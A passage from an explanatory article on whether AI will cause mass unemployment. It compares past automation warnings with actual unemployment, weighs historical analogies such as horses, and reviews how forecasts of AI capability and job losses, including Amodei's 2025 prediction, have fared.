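| Leontief, 1983 | 9.6% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Rifkin, 1995 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 7.4% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

Except in the Depression, unemployment ten years after a warning was never more than half a percentage point higher than when the warning was made. Most of the warnings came during or soon after a slump, when unemployment was already high and people were looking for an explanation. Amodei gave his warning when the rate was 4.2%, so he was not mistaking the effects of an ordinary recession for those of machines. He also had less evidence of job losses than the pessimists of 1964 or 1983 did.

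### Does the past record apply to AI?

The argument for relying on history is that machines have been replacing workers for two hundred years, and no wave of automation has produced lasting mass unemployment. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives a rough estimate of the risk. If an event has not occurred in n periods, its chance in the next one is about 1 ÷ (n + 2). With twenty decades of history, the chance that technology will triple unemployment in the next decade is 1 ÷ 22, or about 5%.

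The rule assumes that this decade will be like earlier ones, and people who expect mass unemployment deny that it will. People still had to do the thinking after tractors and looms were introduced, but AI may do that too. Their standard example is horses, which had no other work to move into once machines replaced them. The number of horses in the US grew for most of the nineteenth century, even as railways spread, because goods still had to get to and from the station. An observer in 1900 could have cited decades of false predictions that machines would replace horses. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 but only 3 million in 1960.

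The comparison is limited because people, unlike horses, can learn a new trade, own shares, vote and buy things. Much of what they spend therefore still pays for other people's work, and they can demand help from the government. The number of horses also fell slowly at first, by about 15% in the ten years after 1915. But if demand for human workers fell that fast and everyone kept looking for a job, unemployment would more than triple.

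Earlier pessimists also believed that machines had begun to do people's thinking. In 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution quoted the Secretary of Labor as saying that new machines had, on average, the skills of a high school graduate. No computer then could have answered a customer's letter, and the committee's prediction failed partly because machines were much less capable than people thought. That reason is not very reassuring now that AI can match professionals on many office tasks. But the computers Leontief wrote about did take over clerical work, and people still found other jobs.

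Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable. Michael Dyer, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, predicted in Pew Research Center's *Code-Dependent* (2017) that AI would replace workers at every level of education within twenty years, but he called the first ten "transitional". Automation has not caused mass unemployment in the decade since, which is consistent with both views.

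The pace of change, more than the kind of work involved, is a reason to doubt that the historical record applies to AI. The US economy absorbed farm job losses of about 0.4% of the labour force a year. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 0.9% of workers a year, roughly twice as fast. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI displaces 7.5% of all jobs in 2029 alone. History gives some reason to think the economy could cope with Goldman's pace, but there is no historical example of automation nearly as fast as the extreme scenario.

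### Why forecasters underestimated AI but overestimated job losses

Recent forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

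| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd himself) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
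| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and a computer checked the proof.

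The same forecasters did well on employment. Todd and most others expected no large effect on jobs or GDP by now, and there has been none. The overestimates came mainly from other people, such as company heads and popular writers. The contrast is partly due to who makes which kind of prediction and which ones the public remembers, since a forecast in 1995 that unemployment would stay near 5% would have drawn little attention.

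Forecasting job losses also requires more knowledge than forecasting test scores, which depend only on the model. The forecaster has to know whether the model can do the rest of the job, whether employers will reorganise around it, whether customers will buy more, and where the workers will go next. People who predict mass unemployment tend to base the prediction only on what the model can do in tests, as Hinton did with radiologists.

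Forecasters' good record on employment may not last, however. Those who correctly expected little effect by 2026 may have been right only because adoption takes time. If AI reaches a given ability years earlier than they expected, it could also start to affect jobs earlier than they expect.

### How the predictions of 2025 are doing

Amodei predicted 18 months ago that unemployment would reach 10 to 20% within one to five years. It did not reach 10% in the first year. To reach 10% by May 2030, the rate would have to rise by 6 points in three and a half years, or 1.7 points a year. It rose faster than that between May 2007 and October 2009, by about 2.3 points a year, so 10% is still possible. Reaching 20% would require a rise of 4.6 points a year, which is twice the pace of that recession and would have to last longer.

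His other prediction, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, is also far from coming true. The largest shortfall researchers have found among young workers in exposed occupations is 19%, and AI may not have caused all of it.

Amodei's position has changed, as Lichtenberg describes. In May 2026 he suggested that when AI automates 90% of a job, people expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. A month later he said that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". It is fairest to judge him on his original statement. If unemployment is still 4% in May 2030, his forecast will have been wrong, though he could still claim that the risk was real.

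The Senate staff's estimate of 97 million jobs lost to AI and other machines covers ten years, of which almost nine remain. If the losses came at an even pace, 800,000 jobs would already be disappearing each month, raising layoffs by about half from their usual level. Layoffs are instead close to a historic low, so the estimate could come true only if the losses were concentrated later in the ten years.

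Predictions about AI itself had closer deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger has judged five well-known predictions, including Hinton's, and counts only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three others missed their 2025 deadlines, including Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce. The site's verdict is harsher than Todd's because it selects the boldest claims and counts predictions that come true a few months late as misses.

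If Amodei's unemployment prediction ran late by the same proportion as the company leaders' predictions that Todd examined, its five-year deadline would move to between 2030 and 2040. But those predictions were about what AI would be able to do, and correctly predicting that has not so far led anyone to predict unemployment correctly.
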